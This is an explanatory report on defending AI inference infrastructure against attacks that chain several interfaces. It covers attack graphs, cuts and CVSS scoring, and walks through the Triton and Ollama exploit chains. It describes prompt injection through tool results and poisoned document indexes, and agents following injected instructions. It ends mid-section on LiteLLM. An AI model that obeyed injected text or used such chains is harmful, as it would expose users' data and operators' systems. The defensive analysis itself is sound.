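# Security of AI inference infrastructure against attacks that combine several interfaces

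## What an AI serving system exposes to outsiders

An AI serving system is the software and hardware that runs a trained model to answer requests, a process called inference. Chat applications, coding assistants and document search depend on such systems. The central program, called the inference engine, loads the model onto processors, schedules requests and produces outputs. vLLM and SGLang are open-source inference engines. Other programs control customer access, fetch files, run tools, train customised versions of the model and let administrators change settings.

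An interface is any point where the system accepts input from, or returns output to, something it does not fully control. The attack surface consists of all the interfaces an attacker can reach, including what each accepts and what it can do. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines a system built on a large language model (LLM) as a set of software components that may include user interfaces, programming interfaces (APIs), databases and modules that process input and output. Such systems face the threats of ordinary software as well as threats aimed at the model, so according to the review, a security assessment has to cover the flaws of every component.

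### The path of one chat request

When a customer of an online assistant types a question and attaches a link to an image, the request first reaches an AI gateway. The gateway routes requests between applications and model providers, and it usually stores the providers' keys, the secret strings that give access to a paid account. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, a guide for operators of its Triton inference server, describes a gateway or proxy that also handles access control, encryption and load balancing, so that Triton receives only "trusted, validated requests".

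The gateway sits on a *trust boundary*, a line where a system should check data or requests because the two sides have different rights. For example, a customer outside the line may ask for text, while a program inside it may be able to load a new model. One check at the line is not enough, because a customer with a valid account can still send a harmful link. NVIDIA advises operators to treat values from an authorised caller's request as untrusted until the server has validated them for their particular use.

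Behind the gateway, the API server handles the web request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments a model works on) and loads any images, audio or video, according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. If the message links to a media file, the server fetches it, which can allow *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). In this attack, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often one the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, a customer might submit the address of the cloud provider's metadata service instead of an image link. Cloud machines query that service for their configuration and sometimes for credentials. vLLM's *Security* documentation lists the metadata service and other internal addresses as possible targets, and recommends that operators restrict media fetching to named domains.

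The tokens then pass to the engine core, which runs the scheduler and manages the KV cache. The scheduler chooses which requests to process at each step. The KV cache stores intermediate results of the attention computation so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier text. A separate worker process controls each graphics processor (GPU), holds model weights in the GPU's memory and performs the calculations. Even a small installation runs several processes. By the vLLM project's count, a typical server with four GPUs runs six, and one with eight GPUs and four parallel copies of the engine runs seventeen.

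vLLM schedules requests from different customers together, lets them use the same caches and does not isolate customers from one another within a server process. This sharing can open a *side channel*, which leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as its timing, rather than through its output. For instance, the first word of a reply arrives sooner when the cache already holds the beginning of the prompt, so an attacker can test guesses about what another user has typed.

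The worker's output becomes text again and, in many systems, goes through a filter. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, describes a pipeline that runs factual and safety checks on each response before the user sees it. If the model outputs a tool call instead of an answer, a tool connector (software that lets a model read from or act on another system, such as a mailbox, database or shell) carries out the call. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this link. The result goes back to the model as new input, the engine runs again, and the reply then streams to the customer.

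Text from strangers can also enter through tool results. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. For example, a web page could contain an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the user's mail. The consequences depend on what the connector can reach. The demonstration code interpreter that works with vLLM runs model-written code in a container, a restricted environment on the host machine. By default, this container inherits the host's network settings, so code shaped by an injected prompt could contact internal services that no customer can address directly. vLLM enables no tool servers by default, so the operator must turn this tool on.

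### Paths that a simple diagram leaves out

In a chat exchange, a user sends a request into the system and gets a response back. Customers and administrators also send in training data, model files and commands, and the processes inside the system exchange messages with each other.

A fine-tuning endpoint lets a customer train a provider's model further on the customer's own data. The customer sends examples and can then use the altered model, so an outsider can influence the model's weights. Fine-tuning also brings private material into the system. Moia and colleagues note that organisations sometimes fine-tune on proprietary data and that a model may later reproduce sensitive content, including API keys, in its answers.

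Model uploads are dangerous because a model package may contain executable code. In NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, some backends, the components that run particular types of model, execute code from the model repository. NVIDIA warns that this code can use whatever files, credentials and network access the server process has, and that Triton doesn't sandbox it. For this reason, Triton disables changes to the repository at run time by default.

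Data files can have the same effect through *unsafe deserialisation*, which means rebuilding program objects from a file or message whose format can carry instructions, without first checking its source. vLLM, for example, keeps compiled models in a cache directory and loads them without a cryptographic integrity check. Some of the formats it loads can run code, so anyone who can write to the directory may be able to run code in the engine.

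Administrators use management interfaces to load models, test connectors, issue keys and change other settings. The difference between *authentication* (who is calling) and *authorisation* (what that caller may do) matters most here. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* describes how a Triton operator can apply this distinction by issuing one set of credentials for inference and another for loading and unloading models.

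vLLM's built-in key is a weaker arrangement. According to vLLM, the key protects only addresses that begin with one of four prefixes. The same web server answers other calls with no key at all, among them an alternative route to inference, a command that pauses generation and a command that updates the model's weights. The calls that load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, do require the key, but it is the same key that admits a chat client. An operator who enables adapter loading at run time has authenticated the caller without deciding whether a chat client should have that power. vLLM's developers recommend placing a proxy in front that admits only listed addresses.

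Management functions and tool connectors often pass a caller's text to another program. This can allow *command injection*, in which an attacker places a command inside a value and the receiving program executes it. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an attacker who inserts a deletion command to remove a victim's entries from a database.

The least visible interfaces are the ports over which the system's own processes communicate. According to the vLLM project, all traffic between machines in a vLLM deployment is insecure by default. PyTorch Distributed, the library that carries much of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. It may also listen on every network interface of a machine, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. PyTorch's developers regard this as intended behaviour for a private network.

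Larger installations may use Ray, a framework for spreading work over many machines. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it. vLLM copies the main process's environment variables to the Ray workers, apart from a short list of exceptions. These variables often hold access tokens, so an operator who meant to keep a cloud storage key only on the front server may have placed it on every GPU machine.

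The table below compares the interfaces for a company that runs its own engine and also offers fine-tuning. The actual rights depend on how the operator configures each part.

| Interface | Who can reach it | What it accepts | Rights of the process behind it | What an attacker would want there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference API | Customers with a key; anyone, on routes without a key check | Prompts, media files, links, generation settings | Reads prompts, fetches links, sends work to the engine | Computing time, other users' prompts, a route to internal addresses |
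| AI gateway | The company's applications; the internet, if exposed | Requests for any connected model provider | Uses the stored provider keys, sees prompts and replies | Provider keys, prompts |
| Tool connector | The model, and indirectly anyone whose text the model reads | Tool calls from the model, results from outside systems | Reads from or acts on a mailbox, database or shell | Private data, actions in the user's name |
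| Fine-tuning endpoint | Customers with an account | Training examples and settings | Reads the base weights, writes new weights | Control of the model's behaviour, other customers' training data |
| Model and adapter upload | Administrators; customers, where the operator allows it | Weight files, configuration, sometimes code | Files, credentials and network access of the server process | Execution of code, weights |
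| Management interface | Administrators; anyone on the same network, where no check exists | Commands to load, pause, reconfigure or update | Changes the engine's state and sometimes its weights | Control of the model's behaviour, new keys, shutdown of the service |
| Internal ports | Any machine that can open a connection | Unencrypted data and control messages | Holds weights and cached prompts; under Ray, often copied credentials | Weights, prompts, credentials, execution of code |
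| Cache directory | Any user or process with write access | Compiled models and other stored files | The engine's own rights | Execution of code inside the engine |

Several rows list the same asset with very different levels of protection. An attacker who uses the inference API must get past a gateway and a key to reach the weights, but one who can open an internal port may face no checks. A port without checks is protected only by being unreachable from outside, and SSRF or a tool that runs code can make it reachable.

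### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

Defenders keep track of software flaws mainly through two public schemes. The first, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), is a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2025-46570 for the cache-timing leak in vLLM. Vendors, researchers and operators use the identifier to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. It does not indicate how serious the flaw is, and the catalogue lags behind discovery. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang. At the time of the report, the engines' developers had confirmed ten, but only two had CVE identifiers, with further requests pending.

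Severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns the system, explains the scoring in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The base score reflects how an attacker can exploit the flaw (over a network or only from the machine itself, with or without an account, and with or without a user's unwitting help) and how much damage this does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Threat metrics adjust the score for evidence of real exploitation, and environmental metrics adjust it for the affected machine's role in a particular organisation.

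Most readers see only the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies base scores for almost all known vulnerabilities and leaves the other adjustments to users. For CVSS version 3, NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page gives four bands: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). Version 4.0 keeps these ranges. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that a base score measures severity and that users should not rely on it alone to assess risk.

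A score also rates one flaw at a time. One of FIRST's examples is a web server that discloses its administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nothing in the description shows that the attacker can reach a login prompt. The score stays the same even if another interface of the same system offers a login prompt.

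FIRST allows analysts to describe several flaws together. In its example, one flaw does great damage but requires a local account. The other lets a remote attacker run code with little direct damage, provided a user takes some small action. The attacker can use the remote flaw to gain the local access that the damaging flaw requires, so an analyst may rate the pair with the easy access of the remote flaw and the heavy damage of the local one. This is guidance and not a formal metric, and it works only if the analyst already knows which flaws can be combined. An operator who sorts a list by base score sees two separate entries, and intended behaviour, such as PyTorch's open ports, may not appear on the list at all.

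### What counts as a combined attack

A combined attack needs two or more interfaces to reach its goal. Banerjee and colleagues argue that combining flaws in different layers lets an attacker begin with weaker access than an isolated attack would require. They rank attackers by access, from remote users, through those with elevated software rights and those who can observe the hardware through software, to those who physically hold the machine. In their illustration, a prompt triggers a bug in a software library, causing repeated memory accesses that flip bits in neighbouring memory, where the model's weights are stored. This route is hypothetical and crosses layers of one machine more than separate interfaces, but the same reasoning applies to interfaces. For example, a customer who cannot connect to an internal port may be able to make the API server connect to it.

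An attack is a combined one if it needs at least two interfaces, so that closing any one of them would stop it. Trying several interfaces until one is breached is not a combined attack, because no attempt depends on another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five interfaces has an independent 10 per cent chance of being breached. An attacker who tries all five succeeds about 41 per cent of the time, and closing one lowers that only to about 34 per cent. An attack that needs two particular interfaces succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and closing either one stops it. Real steps are seldom independent. A password obtained through one interface can make entry through the next almost certain, so a combined attack may succeed much more often than multiplying the separate chances suggests.

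A long attack is not a combined attack either if it uses only one interface. Zhao and colleagues crashed SGLang with individually valid requests, some for the base model and others for adapters, which arrived in bursts while the KV cache was nearly full. The scheduler's record of which adapters the engine had loaded became incorrect, and it produced an invalid batch. The attack takes many requests and careful timing, but every request goes through the inference API, so a defender could in principle observe the entire attack there.

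An SSRF attack uses two interfaces if the forged request goes to an internal management port, because that port also accepts the attacker's input, even though the attacker sends only one request. Such an attack is also a chain, a combined attack in which each step supplies something the next step needs. Here the first step supplies a position inside the network. In other chains it may supply a password, a key or the address of a hidden service. Analysts can draw these dependencies as an attack graph.

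## How combined attacks are mapped

An operator who checks each interface separately can miss a combined attack, because the attacker uses what one interface provides to attack another. Five interfaces form 10 pairs and 60 ordered sequences of three different interfaces, while the eight in the table above form 28 pairs and 336 sequences. Order matters because an attacker may need the result of one step before trying another. For example, an attacker can use an internal name to reach a management API, but only after seeing that name in an error message.

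Most of these sequences achieve nothing. The analyst has to find the few in which one step produces something the next step requires. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, argues that analysts of ordinary computer networks must likewise look beyond isolated flaws to the vulnerabilities that arise from connections between machines.

### Four ways in which interfaces combine

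An attack on one interface may provide the access needed to attack another. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), for example, lets an outsider reach internal ports through the API server. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey of attacks on models that use tools, separates an attacker's goals into enablers, such as gaining privileges, and outcomes, such as stealing data.

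An interface may also leak information that helps an attack elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues describe attackers who infer a model's architecture from the power a chip draws. Knowing the architecture of a closed model helps them copy it or test whether a particular record was in its training data. Leaked information is harder to contain than access, because an operator can close a connection at once, but a leaked internal name stays useful until someone changes it.

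Two interfaces can affect each other through shared state, such as a cache, a stored conversation or a document index. Suppose an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions to an index that a company's assistant searches. Weeks later, an employee asks a related question, the assistant retrieves the document, and the instructions reach the model. The attacker used only the upload interface, and the employee's question was the second step. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this delay as a property of index poisoning, since the planted text stays in the index after the attacker has left.

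An attacker can split an action across interfaces so that each part stays below that interface's alarm threshold. Suppose three interfaces each raise an alarm at 400 records an hour. An attacker who wants 1,000 records within the hour can take about 333 from each without triggering an alarm. If the operator closes one interface, an even split would take 500 from each of the other two and trigger both alarms.

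Lower alert thresholds would catch more of these attacks but also more harmless activity. Jha and colleagues note that administrators who receive too many false alarms often switch the detection system off. They propose matching alerts to the steps of known attack routes instead. Two weak alerts on successive steps of one route are much stronger evidence of an attack than either alone.

### Building an attack graph

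To draw an attack graph, an analyst describes each step of an attack by its preconditions (what must be true before the attacker can take it) and its results (what becomes true afterwards). *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, gives the example of an attacker who copies files to another machine. The attacker needs a copying program, a command shell on the first machine, a network connection between the two machines, and a setting that makes the second machine trust the first. Because all four are required, the graph joins them with an "and" relation. If a different step would also put the attacker's files on the second machine, the graph joins the two steps with an "or" relation.

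A graph can also include steps that involve no software flaw. In an example by Jha and colleagues, an intruder outside a firewall wants administrator rights on a database machine. The intruder takes over a neighbouring machine through its remote-login service, then uses a file-transfer weakness to make the database machine trust that neighbour. The intruder then logs in from the neighbour without a password and exploits a local program to become administrator. Legitimate users rely on the same login function, so a list of flaws would omit it. The network's detection system monitors only traffic from outside, so it misses everything that passes between the two machines.

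The example system below has six flaws. The attacker is a customer who can send prompts, give a connector an address to fetch, upload a model file and reach the management API over the network. The attacker's goal is to steal the keys for the company's accounts with model providers.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| F1: an inference error reveals an internal name | Access to the inference API | The internal name |
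| F2: a management API accepts that name and yields code execution | The internal name and a connection to the management API | Code execution |
| F3: a connector fetches an internal address | The ability to give the connector an address | A request sent from inside the network |
| F4: an internal worker runs code for any local caller | A request sent from inside the network | Code execution |
| F5: the process running the code holds the provider keys | Code execution | The provider keys |
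| F6: an uploaded model file runs code when loaded | Permission to upload a model | Code execution |

The analyst can build the graph in passes, following a procedure from Ammann and colleagues. The first pass applies every flaw whose preconditions the attacker already meets. F1 yields the internal name, F3 yields a request from inside the network, and F6 yields code execution. The second pass uses these gains. F2 and F4 provide two more ways to execute code, while F5 turns the code execution from F6 into possession of the keys. A further pass adds nothing new, so the analyst stops and works backwards from the keys to find every flaw that contributes to reaching them. This search finds three routes:

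- F1 → F2 → F5
- F3 → F4 → F5
- F6 → F5

The route through F6 is the shortest, but it isn't necessarily the easiest. Few customers may have permission to upload models, while anyone with an account can trigger an error.

### Finding a cut

A *cut* is a set of fixes that closes every route to the attacker's goal, so it must fix at least one flaw on each route. Fixing F5 alone is a cut because all three routes pass through it. If the operator cannot fix F5, the routes have no other flaw in common, and the operator needs three fixes. These are F1 or F2, F3 or F4, and F6, which gives four possible combinations. Fixing both F1 and F2 is unnecessary because either fix closes that route.

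An analyst can check a proposed cut quickly by deleting the fixed steps and seeing whether any route to the goal remains, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest cut is much harder. Jha and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the *minimum hitting set* problem, the problem of finding the smallest collection of items that includes at least one member of every given set. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large cases.

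Jha and colleagues suggest a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the step that appears in the most remaining routes. The resulting cut can be larger than the smallest one. If no step appears in more than *d* different sets of steps that reach the goal, it is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as large. In the six-flaw system, F5 appears in three sets, so this limit is about 1.83, but the method does better because it picks F5 first. Each remaining flaw then appears in only one set, which lowers the limit to 1. The method therefore finds one of the smallest cuts, with three fixes.

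One defensive measure may remove several flaws, so an operator may need fewer measures than there are flaws to fix. Requiring every internal service to authenticate its callers could close both F2 and F4, provided that the connector does not hold a credential the worker accepts. Banning model files that contain code would then close F6, so two measures would replace three separate fixes. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* presents a method that also accounts for cost by searching for the cheapest set of changes to the network's initial conditions, such as which services are running.

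A cut applies only to the goal for which the analyst calculated it. After the operator fixes F5 by moving the keys elsewhere, the attacker can still execute code by three routes, and that code may read customers' prompts or change the model's answers. The fix also fails to protect the keys if the process that runs the code can request them from the new key store, because each route then has an extra step but remains open.

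Even a correct cut may be difficult to enforce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines how a hidden compromise could spread through a group of AI agents and cause large-scale destruction. Its model has three families of routes, and a reliable external authorisation check on the agents' actions would close them all. If operators cannot guarantee that check or another one common to all routes, they have to block each way the compromise reaches agents. One such cut requires isolating the agents from each other and from the channel that triggers the attack. If both controls are imperfect, the cut is unreliable, even though both routes appear closed in the diagram.

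### Threat-modelling methods for LLM systems

Threat modelling means identifying possible attacks before they happen. STRIDE, a widely used checklist, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one has taken), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system's components and data flows, then considers which of the six threats apply to each.

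In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built on their earlier STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant. The assistant has a web application, a platform with patient records, a language model, external tools and an orchestrator that coordinates them. Nagaraja and Bahsi combined the STRIDE results with MITRE ATLAS, which lists techniques for attacking AI systems, and the software-security organisation OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications to produce a catalogue of threats at eight security boundaries. Such a catalogue helps an analyst avoid overlooking a type of attack, but it doesn't show which threats lead to others.

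To connect the threats, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew *attack–defence trees*. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches into the steps that could achieve it. If several branches share a step, a tree usually repeats it, while a graph can draw it once. They chose trees partly because analysts can use them early in development, before anyone knows the exact software versions and network rules that attack-graph tools require. They drew one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. They also attached each defence to the steps it would make harder.

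They then scored each step with the exploitability part of CVSS version 3.1:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are attack vector (how close the attacker must be), attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. For most steps, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrowed values from known software flaws that resemble the step. Their method uses the highest score when the attacker has alternatives, since the attacker can choose the easiest, and the lowest when the attacker must complete several steps, since the hardest step limits the attack. The damage is added once, at the goal.

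In the prompt-injection branch, the attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do so, and the easiest, taking over a user's machine, scores 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole route does too. Adding the impact score of 3.60 gives a total of 7.5, which is high on the CVSS scale. Some defences make little difference on their own. For example, multi-factor authentication lowers the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the route stays at 3.89 because the attacker can still take over the user's machine.

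*ATAG* (2025), from researchers at Ben-Gurion University, generates attack graphs for applications made up of several AI agents. It builds on MulVAL, an established tool that derives attack routes from logical rules. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, ATAG adds a description of how the agents connect, rules for their interactions and a database of LLM vulnerabilities. Its developers used it to graph attacks on two applications that combined flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe handling of model output. This shows that ATAG can represent such attacks, but it doesn't establish how often real attackers would follow the predicted routes.

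Surveys start from published attacks instead of a single system. Banerjee and colleagues arranged attacks on AI software and hardware by the phases of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in conventional computing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list each attack surface with its typical preconditions and the routes it opens. They also draw a graph from attacker-controlled content to unsafe actions and mark where a defence could intervene. Moia and colleagues rate the severity of each threat and examine which threats apply to particular uses, such as a chatbot or an agent.

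| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, as Nagaraja and Bahsi used it | A diagram of components and data flows | Threats listed by component and boundary | One model of a healthcare assistant |
| Attack–defence trees with CVSS scores, by Nagaraja and Bahsi | Attacker goals, a threat catalogue, scores of comparable flaws | Scored routes and a comparison of defences | The same healthcare model |
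| *ATAG* | The layout of the agents, interaction rules, a vulnerability database | Attack graphs | Two multi-agent applications |
| Survey by Banerjee and colleagues | Published attacks and CVE entries | Attacks arranged by phase and by the attacker's access | Case studies that combine known attacks |
| Survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun | More than 20 studies, industry reports and standards | Attack surfaces with preconditions and routes, proposed metrics | Comparison with published evidence |
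| Survey by Moia and colleagues | 198 works, most of them chosen from 2,217 search results | Severity ratings, threats and defences by type of use | Threat modelling of example uses |

An operator could use a survey to compile the list of possible steps, STRIDE to check each component for omissions, and a graph or tree to connect the steps. Only the graph or tree identifies a cut. None of the tests in the table compares a method's predictions with the results of real attacks on a running AI service.

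### Severity scores along a chain

An analyst cannot score an attack chain by adding or multiplying the CVSS scores of its flaws. The scores of five minor flaws could add up to more than the scale's maximum, and multiplying the scores would treat them as probabilities, which they are not.

The lowest-score rule used by Nagaraja and Bahsi avoids sums above 10, but it doesn't account for the length of a route. If every step in the six-flaw system had an exploitability of 3.89, the three-step route through F1 would score the same as the two-step route through F6, even though a defender has more opportunities to stop the longer one.

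Another of their rules can misleadingly lower a route's score when an attacker gains an option. They assume that an attack is complex if at least half of the ways to prepare it are complex. Suppose an attacker has one easy way to prepare an injection, and the route scores 3.89. If the attacker discovers a second, more complex way, the injection counts as complex and the score falls to 2.22.

The same thing happens when a defender hardens one of two easy preparations. In an example from Nagaraja and Bahsi, this lowers the score of the injection step, on the reasoning that a foothold which is harder to gain usually leaves the attacker a less favourable environment. But the attacker can still use the other preparation, so the route remains open in an attack graph. An operator can use the scores to decide which routes to examine first, but should use the graph to decide whether a route is closed.

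### Graphs that grow too large

*Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* puts the practical limit for drawing attack graphs by hand at about a hundred nodes (points in the diagram). Jha and colleagues generated theirs with a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. The analyst enters a rule, such as "the intruder never becomes administrator of the database machine", and their modified model checker returns every way of breaking it. When they added two machines and four types of attack to their small example, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. According to Ammann and colleagues, a run of this size, with five machines and eight types of attack, took two hours.

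The graph grows quickly because each node represents a complete state of the network, and every combination of facts can be a separate state. Ammann and colleagues give each fact its own node instead. Their graph for the same problem has at most 229 nodes, and the time to build it grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the problem's size) rather than exponentially.

This saving depends on *monotonicity*, the assumption that an attacker never loses anything already gained. Ammann and colleagues defend it by reporting that their laboratory encoded attacks from courses for security testers for more than a year without finding a serious counterexample. But in the example by Jha and colleagues, the attack on the remote-login service also stops that service, which breaks the assumption. Serving systems also have many temporary conditions. For example, injected text disappears from the model's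 context when a conversation ends, and an engine that crashes restarts with an empty cache. *Safety Graph* (2026), which concerns attacks on industrial control systems, records the conditions that each step makes false as well as those it makes true. Recording both is more accurate, but an analyst who does so can no longer rely on the shortcut of Ammann and colleagues.

### Model behaviour that varies

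In an ordinary attack graph, each step is either possible or impossible. This poorly suits prompt injection, because a model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Jha and colleagues' method lets analysts assign probabilities to some steps and leave the probabilities of others unspecified where they have no data. Analysts can then calculate an intruder's chance of success and compare how much different fixes would reduce it.

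The probability that an attack gets past a language model depends on how often the attacker can try. If an injection works on 5 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The attempts may not be independent, since a model that ignores a text once may ignore it every time. A new version of the model can also change the success rate without any change in the graph. An analyst looking for a cut should therefore treat a route through the model as open even if the model usually refuses, and count it as closed only when a control outside the model blocks it.

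### Flaws that nobody has found

An attack graph can contain only the flaws and connections that the analyst knows about. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) measured how much this matters. They scanned 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations and used MulVAL to classify each machine, based on the scan results, as vulnerable or impossible to compromise. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days. They compromised 29 per cent of the machines classified as impossible to compromise, and were more than three times as likely to succeed against these as against the machines classified as vulnerable.

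Sommestad and Sandström attribute the poor predictions mainly to the scanner's errors and to the way MulVAL interpreted information about vulnerabilities. They do not fault the logic of attack graphs, and they cite earlier work in which scanners detected only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. The exercise was also unusual because its machines were less up to date than those in a typical company and its simulated users opened every link and attachment they received. The 29 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the error rate for AI services. Those services may be harder to map in one respect, because many use connectors written for a single company, and the test networks contained no custom-built applications.

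Unknown flaws affect some cuts more than others. Suppose the operator of the six-flaw system fixes F2, F4 and F6, and an attacker then finds a seventh flaw that also allows code execution. The attacker can reach the keys again through F5. If the operator had instead removed the keys from every process that the attacker's code can reach, the new flaw would not expose them. Fixes close to the attacker's goal protect against unknown flaws earlier in the route, but only if the analyst knows where every copy of the keys is.

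## Chains of software flaws across server interfaces

In the six-flaw system, an attacker learns an internal name from an error message and then uses it at another interface. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025, describes a real chain of this kind in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. In 2026, other researchers published chains in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, and in LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. Each chain could let someone without an account access secrets or take control of an exposed server.

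### Triton: a name in an error message

Triton passes each request to a backend suited to the model. In the Python backend, one component receives requests and a separate process runs the model's code. The two exchange data through *shared memory*, a region of memory that several processes can open by name. Some other backends depend on the Python backend, so a server may run it even if none of the operator's models appear to need it.

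At the start, the attacker can only send requests to the inference API. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* reports that authentication is optional for most of Triton's routes and off by default, so the attacker may not need an account. The attacker sends a very large request, the backend fails to enlarge its shared memory, and the error message includes the full name of that internal memory region. Triton did not remove internal details from errors before returning them, so the attacker learns a name that would be impractical to guess.

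The attacker then uses Triton's public shared-memory API, which lets clients avoid sending large amounts of data over the network. A client registers the name of an existing region, and Triton reads the model's input from that region or writes the output there. Wiz found that the API did not check whether a region belonged to the client or to Triton. An attacker could therefore register the leaked name and send ordinary inference requests that read from or wrote to the backend's private memory.

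This memory also holds the backend's control data, including pointers (stored memory addresses) and a queue of internal messages. An attacker who alters a pointer can make the backend access memory outside the region, and one who forges a message can make it process false instructions. The backend does not properly validate this data, which only its own processes are supposed to write. Wiz says an attacker could use these techniques to run code and take full control of the server, but it withheld the details.

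Other findings support this last step. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) credits two contestants in the Pwn2Own hacking competition with finding a flaw in how Triton handles internal messages. A malformed message could cause a write past the end of a buffer, and an attacker could combine this with other flaws to run code as root, the account with full administrator rights. NVIDIA's August *Security Bulletin* (2025) also lists a flaw that lets an attacker cause an out-of-bounds read, which is a read beyond the intended memory, by manipulating shared-memory data.

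NVIDIA released the fixes in version 25.07. Wiz and NVIDIA tell operators to upgrade but do not describe the changes to the code. In principle, fixing either of the first two steps would break the chain. Removing the name from the error message would hide it from the attacker, but the API would still accept the name if another flaw revealed it. An ownership check in the API would protect the region even from an attacker who knew the name.

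The following month, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw that let an attacker corrupt memory by identifying and accessing the region used by the Python backend, so the August release had not closed every way to reach that region. The flaw did not necessarily give attackers another way to take over the server, since NVIDIA lists only denial of service as a possible result.

### Ollama: secrets inside a model file

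*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, describes a chain of three API calls that copies private data out of an Ollama server. Ollama requires no authentication by default, so anyone who can reach the server over a network can make these calls. A standard installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but an operator can open it to the network, and Ollama's Docker image does so by default. Cyera put the number of Ollama servers exposed to the internet at about 300,000.

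The attacker first uploads a model file in GGUF, a common format for model weights. A GGUF file declares the size of each tensor (an array of numbers) and then supplies the numbers. The attacker's file declares a tensor much larger than the data it supplies. The upload function accepts this malformed file, but the upload alone gives the attacker no private data.

Next, the attacker calls the function that creates a model from an uploaded file. While creating the model, Ollama can *quantise* it, which means converting its weights to a different number format, usually to save memory. Vulnerable versions did not check the declared size against the amount of data in the file. If a file declared 10 megabytes but contained only 1, for example, Ollama would read that megabyte and then 9 megabytes of neighbouring memory, writing the contents into the new model file.

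The neighbouring memory can contain other users' prompts, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables with access keys. If engineers have connected a coding assistant to Ollama, the memory may also contain output from the assistant's tools. At this stage, the attacker has made the server write this material to a file but cannot yet read it.

The final call uses Ollama's push function, which uploads a model to another server. The attacker names a server they control, and Ollama sends it the file. The function did not check whether the caller was allowed to export the model or whether the operator had approved the destination.

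The upload and the export each look normal on their own. Users regularly upload GGUF files to Ollama, and the push function exists to send models elsewhere. A filter could detect the false size by parsing the uploaded file, but not by checking only the file type and the caller's address. A monitor on outgoing traffic would show a model leaving through the intended function, with nothing to indicate that it contained another user's conversation.

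Ollama's patch compares the declared number of values with the actual size of the buffer before quantisation begins. This check breaks the chain at the second call, so the pushed file no longer contains stolen memory. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released the fix, version 0.17.1, on 25 February, more than two months before Cyera's disclosure.

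The patch does not change the push function, so if a later flaw placed private data in a model file, an attacker could export it in the same way. Cyera therefore also recommends an authentication proxy and strict egress controls, which restrict where a system may send data. On an unpatched server, egress controls could prevent the export but not the collection of secrets in a file, and a proxy would not stop an employee with a valid account from making the three calls.

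### LiteLLM: a connection test that starts programs

LiteLLM can connect to an MCP server in several ways. With the *stdio* transport, it starts the server as a program on its own machine and communicates with it through standard input and output. LiteLLM provides two functions for administrators who want to test such a connection before saving it. Both accept a full configuration, including which program to start.

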